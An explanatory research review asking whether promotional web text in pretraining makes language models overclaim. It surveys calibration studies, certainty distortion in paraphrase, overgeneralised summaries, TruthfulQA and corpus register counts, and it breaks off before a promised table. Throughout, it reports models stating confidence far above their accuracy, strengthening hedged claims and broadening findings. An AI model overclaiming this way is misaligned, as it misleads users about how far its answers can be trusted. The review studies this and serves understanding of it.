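# Does promotional web text in pretraining teach language models to overclaim?

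## What overclaiming is and how it is measured

Overclaiming means stating something more strongly or more broadly than the speaker's evidence or accuracy warrants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often overclaim by giving wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined a question, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). One suspected cause is the text that models learn from. Much of it comes from the web, where many pages are written by people who are selling something and seldom mention their doubts.

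Suppose two people predict whether Northfield will beat Ashdown at football on Saturday. A tipster who sells picks might write, "Northfield win this one, guaranteed. They never lose the big games. Get on now before the price goes." A careful analyst might write, "Northfield are slight favourites. They have won four of their last six at home, so I think their chance is about 55%, and it may be lower if the goalkeeper is still injured." Both pick the same team, and if Northfield win, both look right. But if the team they pick wins 55 out of 100 matches like this one, the analyst's estimate fits the results, while the tipster's guarantee is wrong 45 times.

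The tipster's answer is tout text, which is promotional text that gives advice or predictions whose accuracy nobody has checked. Examples include betting tips, trading courses and self-help promises. Promotional text is any text whose main purpose is to sell or persuade, so it also includes product pages, advertisements and sales letters. Boosters are words or phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "guaranteed" and "never". Hedges, such as "I think", "about" and "may", weaken a claim. Ulmer and colleagues, who call boosters strengtheners, point out that speakers use them to persuade, and that people hedge out of politeness as well as doubt.

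A booster is therefore not proof of overclaiming, since a speaker can justifiably say "definitely" about something they know. "Northfield win on Saturday" has no booster but still overclaims, because it leaves out the hedge. A claim can also be too broad, however mildly the analyst puts it. Six matches are not enough to support "home teams win derbies".

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers choose the data mixture, which is the proportion of each source or kind of text, and usually apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which documents to keep. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. For example, if given the opening of a betting column, it writes more of the column. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning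 on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Overclaiming could enter at either stage, so post-training is a serious alternative to any explanation based on web text.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers who study overconfidence measure at least three different things, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer, read from its output distribution. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and use the probability of the chosen letter. A free-form answer has no single token to look at, so they often sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree.

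Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses about its answer, either as a number ("I am 90% sure") or in words ("fairly certain"). Most papers call it verbalized confidence.

The strength of the prose is how firmly its sentences state the claim, whether or not the model reports any confidence. For the same answer, a model might assign Northfield a probability of 0.5, write "80% confident" when a user asks, and produce a match preview with no hedging, which is normally all the user sees.

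### Expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 45% confidence, it is right about 45 times in 100. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

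ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%, so the gap is 0.20. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

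One limitation of ECE is that it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a study of overclaiming also has to check whether confidence is above or below accuracy in each group of answers. If the model had got 32 of those 40 answers right, it would have been underconfident on them and the ECE would have risen to 0.20, even though its average confidence (78%) would have been only four points above its accuracy (74%).

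ECE also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the original example 66 answers are right, so a model that gave all hundred answers a confidence of 66% would have an ECE of zero, the best possible score, but its user couldn't tell which answers to trust. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The hundred answers in the example score about 0.55.

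### How far the three come apart

Language models' stated confidence correlates only weakly with their internal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 publicly available models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, then compared the ratings with the probability each model gave its chosen option. At the level of individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135. It was low partly because smaller base models often wrote 8 or 10 regardless of the question, so their ratings varied too little to track the probabilities.

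Models' stated confidence is also too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models, reports that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. For example, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, got 15.7% of its questions right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.497 by token probability and 0.783 by stated confidence. With accuracy that low, a model can only reach an ECE of 0.783 by claiming near-certainty on almost every question.

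A model's stated confidence is better evidence that it will stick with an answer than that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model later received its own answer back and chose between passing it on to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models running without extended reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Numerical ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was about 0.02.

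Studies disagree about the ranking. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to models in each of seven languages. They found token probabilities best calibrated, followed by agreement among sampled answers, then hedges, and finally stated numbers. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, including one in which stated scores beat sampled probabilities. It also shows that the way of measuring can reverse the result even for the same answers. Comparing ECE figures is therefore risky unless they come from the same experiment.

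How assertive a model's prose sounds is also only loosely related to the confidence it states. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements true or false, explain each verdict and score its own uncertainty. A second model, fine-tuned on texts scored by human coders, then rated how assertive each explanation sounded. Assertiveness and certainty correlated at 0.3. In a follow-up with 467 American respondents, the correlation fell close to zero. That result deserves less weight, because the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, which by itself weakens the correlation. The certainty score, which the paper calls "internal", is a number that GPT-4 stated and the researchers recalibrated, so the study compares the prose with stated confidence.

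Scoring prose for overclaiming requires deciding how likely each hedge says a claim is. Terranova and colleagues had about ten annotators per language give lower and upper bounds for the probability that an AI model seemed to assign to its answer. For English expressions, the intervals averaged 23 points wide. Older studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite found that people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Scores from a method that converts each hedge into one number are subject to all of this variation.

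### What happens to doubt in rewriting

Calibration tests need questions with known answers. Another approach is to give a model a sentence that expresses some doubt, ask for the same meaning in other words, and check whether the doubt is still there. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, using 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased all of them. The models also rewrote the science sentences as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. In one case, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size."

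The researchers call any such shift, up or down, certainty distortion. To detect it, they had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare each original with its rewrite, unlabelled and in both orders, and pick the more certain one. They checked this judge against 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed rather poorly with one another, and the judge's choices correlated better with their average opinion (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). Because the differences in meaning are so subtle, the direction of the shifts is probably more reliable than the exact rates, which the following table gives as percentages of rewrites.

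| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But on science sentences, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and on X-ray sentences, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. The bias can build up over repeated paraphrasing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own X-ray paraphrases, the share of sentences more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

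Bigger models preserved certainty only somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 altered the certainty of 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 altered certainty slightly more often than its nano version, though fewer of its changes raised it. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty, on top of instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing, made increases and decreases about equally common, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty.

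The news-style column is the most relevant to the question about web text. A register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or persuasion, and science journalism is a register that tends to drop hedges. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may learn the conventions of each register in pretraining and apply them regardless of what the source sentence expressed. They did not test this, and they name post-training as another possible cause. They did test whether models strengthen claims they already treated as true, and found no meaningful relation. News versions of the same findings by human writers shifted certainty in only 23.9% of cases, according to the same judge, which complicates the register explanation. The comparison is not controlled, but a model that only reproduced the average habits of science news would have distorted certainty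 less than these models did.

Hedges might still be informative if each model used them consistently in its own way. A model could attach "perhaps" to answers in which it has high internal confidence, and a user who learned this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Their prompts told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one marker per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled further answers and took the share that did not contradict it as the model's internal confidence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given marker and called the result marker internal confidence. If it were 0.82 for "probably" and 0.79 for "possibly", for example, a reader would learn almost nothing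 from the choice between them.

Within a data set, different markers had similar average confidence, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of the mean, depending on the model. A marker's average predicted the confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same task and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different task. The order of the markers looked more stable when the list included an entry for no hedge at all. When the researchers removed that entry, the average correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Larger models used markers more consistently across tasks but did not distinguish between them any better.

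Whether a model hedges therefore seems to be a much better sign of its internal confidence than which hedge it picks. Counting hedged and unhedged sentences is crude but defensible, while a fine scale of hedges is much harder to justify as a measure of internal confidence. However, the prompts told the models to hedge, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would hedge without being told to.

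### Findings that grow in the summary

The breadth of a claim has to be measured separately. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three changes: dropping the numbers and the sample to make a claim about a whole category, which linguists call a generic ("parental warmth is protective"); moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one of their examples, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide at two specified doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and left out the doses,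 the comparison and the time limit.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained this kind of broad conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarise the abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2. On full medical articles, the three models tested had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds on abstracts. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results are still evidence that models that learn from the web do not always overgeneralise, because the Claude models' summaries were statistically indistinguishable from the abstracts.

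Peters and Chin-Yee coded how each conclusion was worded and compared it with the original text. They did not check whether the broader claim might be true. Many of the broad summaries also kept words such as "suggests" or "may", so counting hedges would not have flagged them. Breadth and strength may even respond differently to the same setting. At temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely words, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion increased.

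Scientists also overclaim, so models might learn to do it from research papers as well as from promotional text. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to grade how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. In most fields other than the humanities and social sciences, the discussion section tended to state the result more cautiously than the abstract or the conclusion. A model trained mostly on abstracts would still learn from inflated claims even if its data contained no advertising. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated generic statements of findings higher than laypeople did, and a proposed explanation is that developers fine-tune models to trust scientific sources.

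Evidence connecting wording to training text is more limited. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty and doubt in public collections of books, news, Reddit comments and other text, and found that their frequencies vary considerably between kinds of text. The markers most common in those collections also tended to be the most common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. But Ulmer and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on those collections, and any two large samples of English would share some of their most common words.

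A clean test would pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training data included promotional text, then compare their expected calibration error (ECE), hedging and summaries. No published study appears to have done this. Existing experiments vary other things, some closer to this comparison than others, so any estimate of how much overclaiming comes from promotional text in pretraining has to rely on indirect evidence.

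## Why copying sales talk might make a model overclaim, and why it might not

The case against tout text is an argument about imitation, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pretrained model reproduces the distribution of the text it learned from.
2. Tout text sounds confident whether or not it is accurate.
3. Many questions that people put to chatbots resemble the prompts that tout text answers.
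4. The model's answers to those questions therefore inherit the confidence of tout text.

The way pretraining works supports the claim that models reproduce the text they are trained on. The training loss is lowest when the probability a model gives each next token matches how often that token follows the same context in the training data. The loss does not depend on whether Northfield went on to win. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for models trained on numerical records instead, says a language model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also reports results suggesting that models' stated confidence mimics the language of the training set.

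Tout text is confident almost by definition, since a tipster who sells picks has little reason to admit doubt. Nobody has checked its accuracy. The claim that users' questions resemble the titles of sales pages is only partly true. "Who will win on Saturday?" and "How do I make money trading options?" could both be titles of pages that sell something, but "Why does ice float?" probably couldn't.

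### A perfect predictor that overclaims

Suppose the match between Northfield and Ashdown is really a coin toss. Tipsters wrote 80% of the pages about it, and 90% of their pages call one team "certain to win". Analysts wrote the other 20% and use the phrase on 5% of their pages. If a prompt about the match gives no further clue to who is writing, a model that predicts these pages perfectly will use the phrase this often:

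P(phrase given prompt) = sum over sources of P(source given prompt) × P(phrase given source)

= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

So the model calls a coin toss certain in 73% of its previews. More training on the same pages wouldn't change this, because 73% already matches the rate in the text.

The model's internal confidence could be perfectly calibrated even when its writing overclaims. If half the pages predict a Northfield win and half an Ashdown win, the model gives each name a probability of 50%, which is right if the teams are evenly matched. A calibration test based on token probabilities would detect no problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was highly calibrated in this sense after pretraining, on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. That result doesn't show how confidently the same model would have written a match preview.

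If the user instead asks for a cautious estimate with the evidence behind it, and this wording makes the source 90% likely to be an analyst, the model writes "certain to win" 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the time, even though its parameters and training data haven't changed.

The formula simplifies by assuming that the prompt affects the phrase only through the source, but the idea behind it has some support. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, surveyed earlier findings and argued that a model can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced a text, and that these inferences influence what it writes next. *R²A* (2026) uses an equation of the same form to describe a model's behaviour, with personas in place of sources. The equation doesn't require the network to have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

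Telling sources apart also lowers a model's pretraining loss. In the example, the average loss from predicting whether a page contains "certain to win" is 0.84 bits without information about who wrote the page and 0.43 bits with it.

The model's wording therefore depends on which source the prompt evokes, and the share of tipster text in the whole corpus is a poor guide to that. If a developer doubled the corpus by adding computer code, the share of tipster pages would halve, but given a prompt about the match, the source would still be 80% likely to be a tipster. Filtering also has less effect than one might expect. Removing half the tipster pages would leave 40 for every 20 by analysts, and the model would still write the phrase 62% of the time. Removing 90% of them would lower that to 29%.

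The balance between sources on the same topic matters most when the prompt gives little evidence of who is writing. If the writer has a 20% chance of being an analyst and an 80% chance of being a tipster, the prompt has to be 36 times as common before an analyst's text as before a tipster's to raise the analyst's chance to 90%. A prompt like "Who wins on Saturday?" is unlikely to favor the analyst that strongly.

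Post-training could change how likely a model is to copy sales talk, whatever the prompt. Marks and colleagues proposed a Persona Selection Model in 2026. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns to simulate many people and characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant is careful, a betting question in a chat might not lead the model to imitate a tipster.

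### How a style could spread

The formula assumes that a model learns each source separately. In a real network, the same parameters help produce betting tips, chemistry answers and medical summaries, so training on tipsters' writing could make the model more assertive on topics tipsters never write about. A model can also misjudge which source it should imitate, and give some weight to the tipster when nothing in the prompt suggests one.

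*Story Imprinting* offers some evidence that traits in training text can spread to the assistant. It fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and traits of those characters appeared in the assistant even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Other work has found that fine-tuning on bad advice can change answers on other topics. But fine-tuning trains a model on a large amount of one kind of text at the end of its training. In pretraining, the model sees promotional text mixed with everything else, so it has far more chance to learn where the style belongs.

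Overclaiming learned in pretraining could carry over to the finished assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, the assistant also inherits the values in those fragments, and could inherit a tipster's certainty. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for traits such as evil at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The method is to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, add it while the model writes, and have another model score the text for that trait. According to *Story Imprinting*, such directions emerge early in pretraining and still work after post-training. If expressing certainty has its own direction, tipsters' sales talk might strengthen it early and the assistant might keep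 it, but these experiments did not test degrees of confidence.

### Imitative falsehoods

The best-known evidence that models copy errors from web text is the benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The paper distinguishes two reasons for a false answer. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough. It also said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people often write that. Lin and colleagues called the second kind of error an imitative falsehood, a false answer with a high likelihood on the training distribution. A model that learns this distribution better should make fewer multiplication errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

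TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The models' answers were judged by hand. Larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful, as the percentages in the table show. The last three rows are for the largest model with different text before the question. The "Professor" prompt told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The conspiracist prompt gave examples of answers by a conspiracy theorist.

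| GPT-3 model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| 175 billion, Professor | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| 175 billion, conspiracist | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

Much of the decline in truthfulness with model size comes from small models giving uninformative answers more often. "I have no comment" and tautologies both count as true. The largest model gave a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model could score by avoiding the question.

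Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have made it look worse than the smaller versions. To check, they wrote 380 more questions without this filter, and the largest model still scored below the smallest. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, for example by asking about chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. The larger models did better on these trivia questions, so the form of the questions can't explain their lower scores on the originals.

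The effect of the prompt is more relevant to sales talk than the effect of model size. The same network was truthful 58%, 20% or 12.5% of the time depending on the text before the question, as the source formula would predict. Asked for great investments with no risk, GPT-3 recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies under the conspiracist prompt and declined to comment under the Professor prompt. When the question was presented as part of a blog post, it recommended buying a house. But the Professor prompt gives an explicit instruction as well as describing a speaker, and most of its advantage came from the model declining to answer. The blog-post prompt, the closest of the three to ordinary web text, made answers more truthful than the default did.

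One pair of GPT-3's answers looks very much like sales talk. When asked how to invest and guarantee beating inflation, the model listed stocks, bonds and real estate. When the question was reworded to ask which investments are "sure to outperform" inflation, it answered that "investments in gold and silver are sure to outperform the rate of inflation". It repeated "sure to outperform" from the question, so users who write in promotional language may get promotional answers.

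However, TruthfulQA was designed to test whether answers are false, not whether their confidence matches their accuracy, so it measures overclaiming only incidentally. It gives a little credit for hedging a myth. When the question was how much of the brain people use, the answer "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%" scored 0.2 out of 1, while a flat falsehood scored 0.

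### What happened to inverse scaling

Larger models did not keep doing worse. Lin and colleagues later added results to their paper showing that scores on the multiple-choice task rose with size among the largest versions of three newer models, from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. *WebGPT* (2021) gave GPT-3 a text browser and trained it with human feedback, and larger versions gave a higher share of true and informative answers.

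Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found a similar reversal on other tasks. They tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks where larger models had done worse. On six of them, performance fell up to a certain model size and then rose again. They suggest, but did not test, that medium-sized models learn a misleading easier task, such as repeating a familiar phrase, and that only large ones can ignore it. TruthfulQA was not among the eleven, but they note that earlier work had found a U-shape there too.

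Post-training accounts for part of the recovery. OpenAI reported that the base GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought large improvements. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured an average 25% drop in TruthfulQA accuracy after preference training, most of it from the initial fine-tuning on example answers. The effect of post-training on truthfulness evidently depends on the model and the data.

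Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seem to improve with model size even in base models. Base models still score well below chat models of the same general ability. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training makes models substantially more truthful.

Later scores need some caution because the style of an answer partly reveals whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, including hedging, length and negation. Without seeing any questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of individual answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. The true answers contain slightly more hedging, and 25% of them open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model that had only learned to prefer careful-sounding answers would therefore score higher. But the ranking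 of models stayed much the same on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, so style probably doesn't explain why some models beat others.

The end of inverse scaling is evidence against the idea that better imitation must produce more falsehoods, but weaker evidence against imitation as a general explanation. A larger model may be better both at reproducing a myth and at recognising that the prompt calls for an answer from someone who knows it is a myth, and the source formula doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

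### Truthful and untruthful personas

If models do recognise speakers, they might sort them by reliability. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful sources resemble one another, such as in their formality and their agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups them into a truthful persona. The model would then infer from a prompt whether that persona is speaking. Under this hypothesis, it could do so only if truthful sources share features in the pretraining data.

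In one test, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained a linear classifier on Alpaca's internal activations as it processed a TruthfulQA question, to predict whether its answer would be true. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 65%, above chance, before Alpaca began its answer. They acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up on the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

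They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. According to an automatic judge, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers cut them to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. Since facts about blood types don't help a model answer a question about climate, they concluded that fine-tuning had selected a persona the model already had. On a separate set of misconceptions, though, training on true answers raised the figure only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, and training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Part of the large gain on TruthfulQA may therefore have come from the model learning to start its answers with "no".

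A third experiment is the most useful of the three here because it controlled the training data. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations, each labelled with the name of an invented agent. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so one agent might give 5 for an operation on 3 and 2 while another gave 1. In one version of the data, two agents were mostly truthful on all four operators and a third was mostly untruthful. In the other, each of the three was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between agents. Four further agents appeared with only three of the operators, and Joshi and colleagues tested what the model would write for them on the fourth.

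When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the model gave true answers for an agent who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had not. Without such a group, its answers followed no clear pattern, and it gave false answers for the most truthful of the new agents. Probes of the model trained with the truthful group could recover both the true and the false answer from its activations, whichever agent was speaking, so it seems to have computed both and then selected one.

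If the same were true of wording, a model might be able to give both a hedged and an unhedged version of an answer, and post-training could change which one it writes without teaching it anything new. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, which labeled every speaker by name and made true and false answers equally easy to compute.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the need for a recognisable style. Their toy data consisted of pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. If a share ρ of the pairs is correct, a model that works out which kind it is looking at saves up to the following amount of loss, in bits, when predicting the second fact:

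H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is largest, at one bit, when half the pairs are correct. Small transformers first memorised the facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model from Meta, the right answer was 4.55 times less likely when the prompt followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones.

It is less certain whether falsehoods cluster as strongly on the web. Ravfogel and colleagues found that event mentions labelled "certain-false" occurred together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events the article presents as not having happened, so it captures denials and cancellations more than journalists' errors.

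Neither study measured confidence, and a truthful persona may not necessarily hedge. Phrases like "I think" seldom appear in encyclopaedias and textbooks, because somebody has checked most of the content. A model that used the same flat tone for facts it hadn't learned would overclaim even if its training data contained no promotional text.

Prediction training alone also doesn't seem to remove a consistent convention. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the correct answer and once with an error. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, compared with 50% for a model that only copied frequencies. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, it gave the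 correct answer 48.8%, so it had no preference for the truth. Boosting in tout text looks more like the single rule, since "certain" follows whichever team the tipster picks. If the result carries over from mathematics to wording, more pretraining on the same text won't remove the boosting.

### What the rival accounts predict

The main alternative to imitation is post-training, where graders may reward answers that sound sure. A model may also write high confidence by default. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced overstated confidence to a small set of components that were insensitive to whether the answer was right. Changing only the top ten improved calibration considerably. This explains how a model produces its confidence ratings but not where the overconfidence came from. The models had already been through post-training, which the paper names as a possible contributor, and pretraining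 text could be another. Kalai and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation of hallucination, in which even a calibrated model must make some things up.

The accounts differ in where they expect overclaiming and in what should happen if a developer removes tout text from pretraining:

| Account | Where models should overclaim | Effect of removing tout text | Role of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
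| Copying tout text when the prompt evokes it | Betting, investing, self-help and similar topics | Large on those topics, small elsewhere | Can reduce it by evoking a more careful speaker |
| Tout style spreading through shared parameters | Also on topics that touts never write about | Some reduction everywhere | May preserve the style in the assistant |
| Copying the flat tone of reference text | Factual questions the model can't answer | Little or none | Can reduce it by rewarding admissions of doubt |
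| Rewards for sounding sure | Wherever graders prefer confident answers | Little or none | Main cause, so base models should overclaim less |
| High confidence by default | Wherever accuracy is low | Depends on where the default came from | May create or strengthen the default |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The clearest evidence that a model copies tout text would be if changing the pretraining data, with post-training held constant, changed its betting answers but not its chemistry answers. Labeling each page with its source would be another test, since labels should help most if the model overclaims because it misidentifies the source.

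Overconfidence that varies between tasks doesn't by itself show that a model is imitating different speakers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found such variation, with the worst failures where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread over several answers. Imitation could explain this, but so could a model claiming the same confidence on every task. If it always claimed 90% confidence, it would be overconfident by 10 points on a task where it was right 80% of the time, and by 70 points where it was right 20% of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare topics on which the model is equally accurate.

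## How much promotional text training corpora contain

The amount of promotional language a model could learn to imitate depends on how much of it is in the training data and which topics it covers. The companies behind the best-known chatbots rarely describe their training data in enough detail to measure this, so the available figures come from public corpora. Most of these start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, and are too large to sort by hand. Researchers instead define several kinds of text, have people or a large language model label a sample, and train a small classifier on that sample to label the rest. The resulting counts depend on both the definitions and the classifier.

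### Persuasion as a register

HPLT v2, a public collection of web text in 193 languages, comes with register labels from a classifier that scores each page on nine main registers and 25 subregisters. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) gave an English page every label for which it scored at least 0.4, so a page could have one label, several or none. The table shows roughly how many tokens they found for each main register.

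| Register | Typical content | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive Discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine Translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to-Instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
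| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Persuasion is the third largest register, with about 15% of the total, though this percentage is rough because pages can have several labels or none. Descriptions of a thing or person are a subregister of Informational Description, yet they account for more tokens (781 billion) than the whole register, possibly because the main figures leave out pages with more than one label. If so, the 421 billion tokens counted as persuasion exclude pages that mix persuasion with opinion or instructions, as much promotional text probably does.

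Myntti and colleagues used a deduplicated but otherwise uncleaned version of the corpus, because cleaning might remove some registers more than others. Their counts therefore describe web text before quality filtering. Developers have a reason to filter out the promotional register, since a model trained on it alone did comparatively badly on standard tests.

### What quality filters leave

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured the mix of page formats and topics in a corpus of 200 billion tokens before and after filtering. The corpus had already been deduplicated and put through a set of rules that remove obvious junk. They gave each page one format, such as "Product Page", and one topic, such as "Finance & Business", from lists of 24 each. To do this, they labelled a sample with Llama 3.1 405B and trained a classifier about 3,000 times smaller to reproduce its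 labels.

They then applied two widely used quality filters and kept the 30 billion or so highest-scoring tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. The DCLM filter scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference set, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives percentages of tokens for the formats most likely to contain promotional or tout text.

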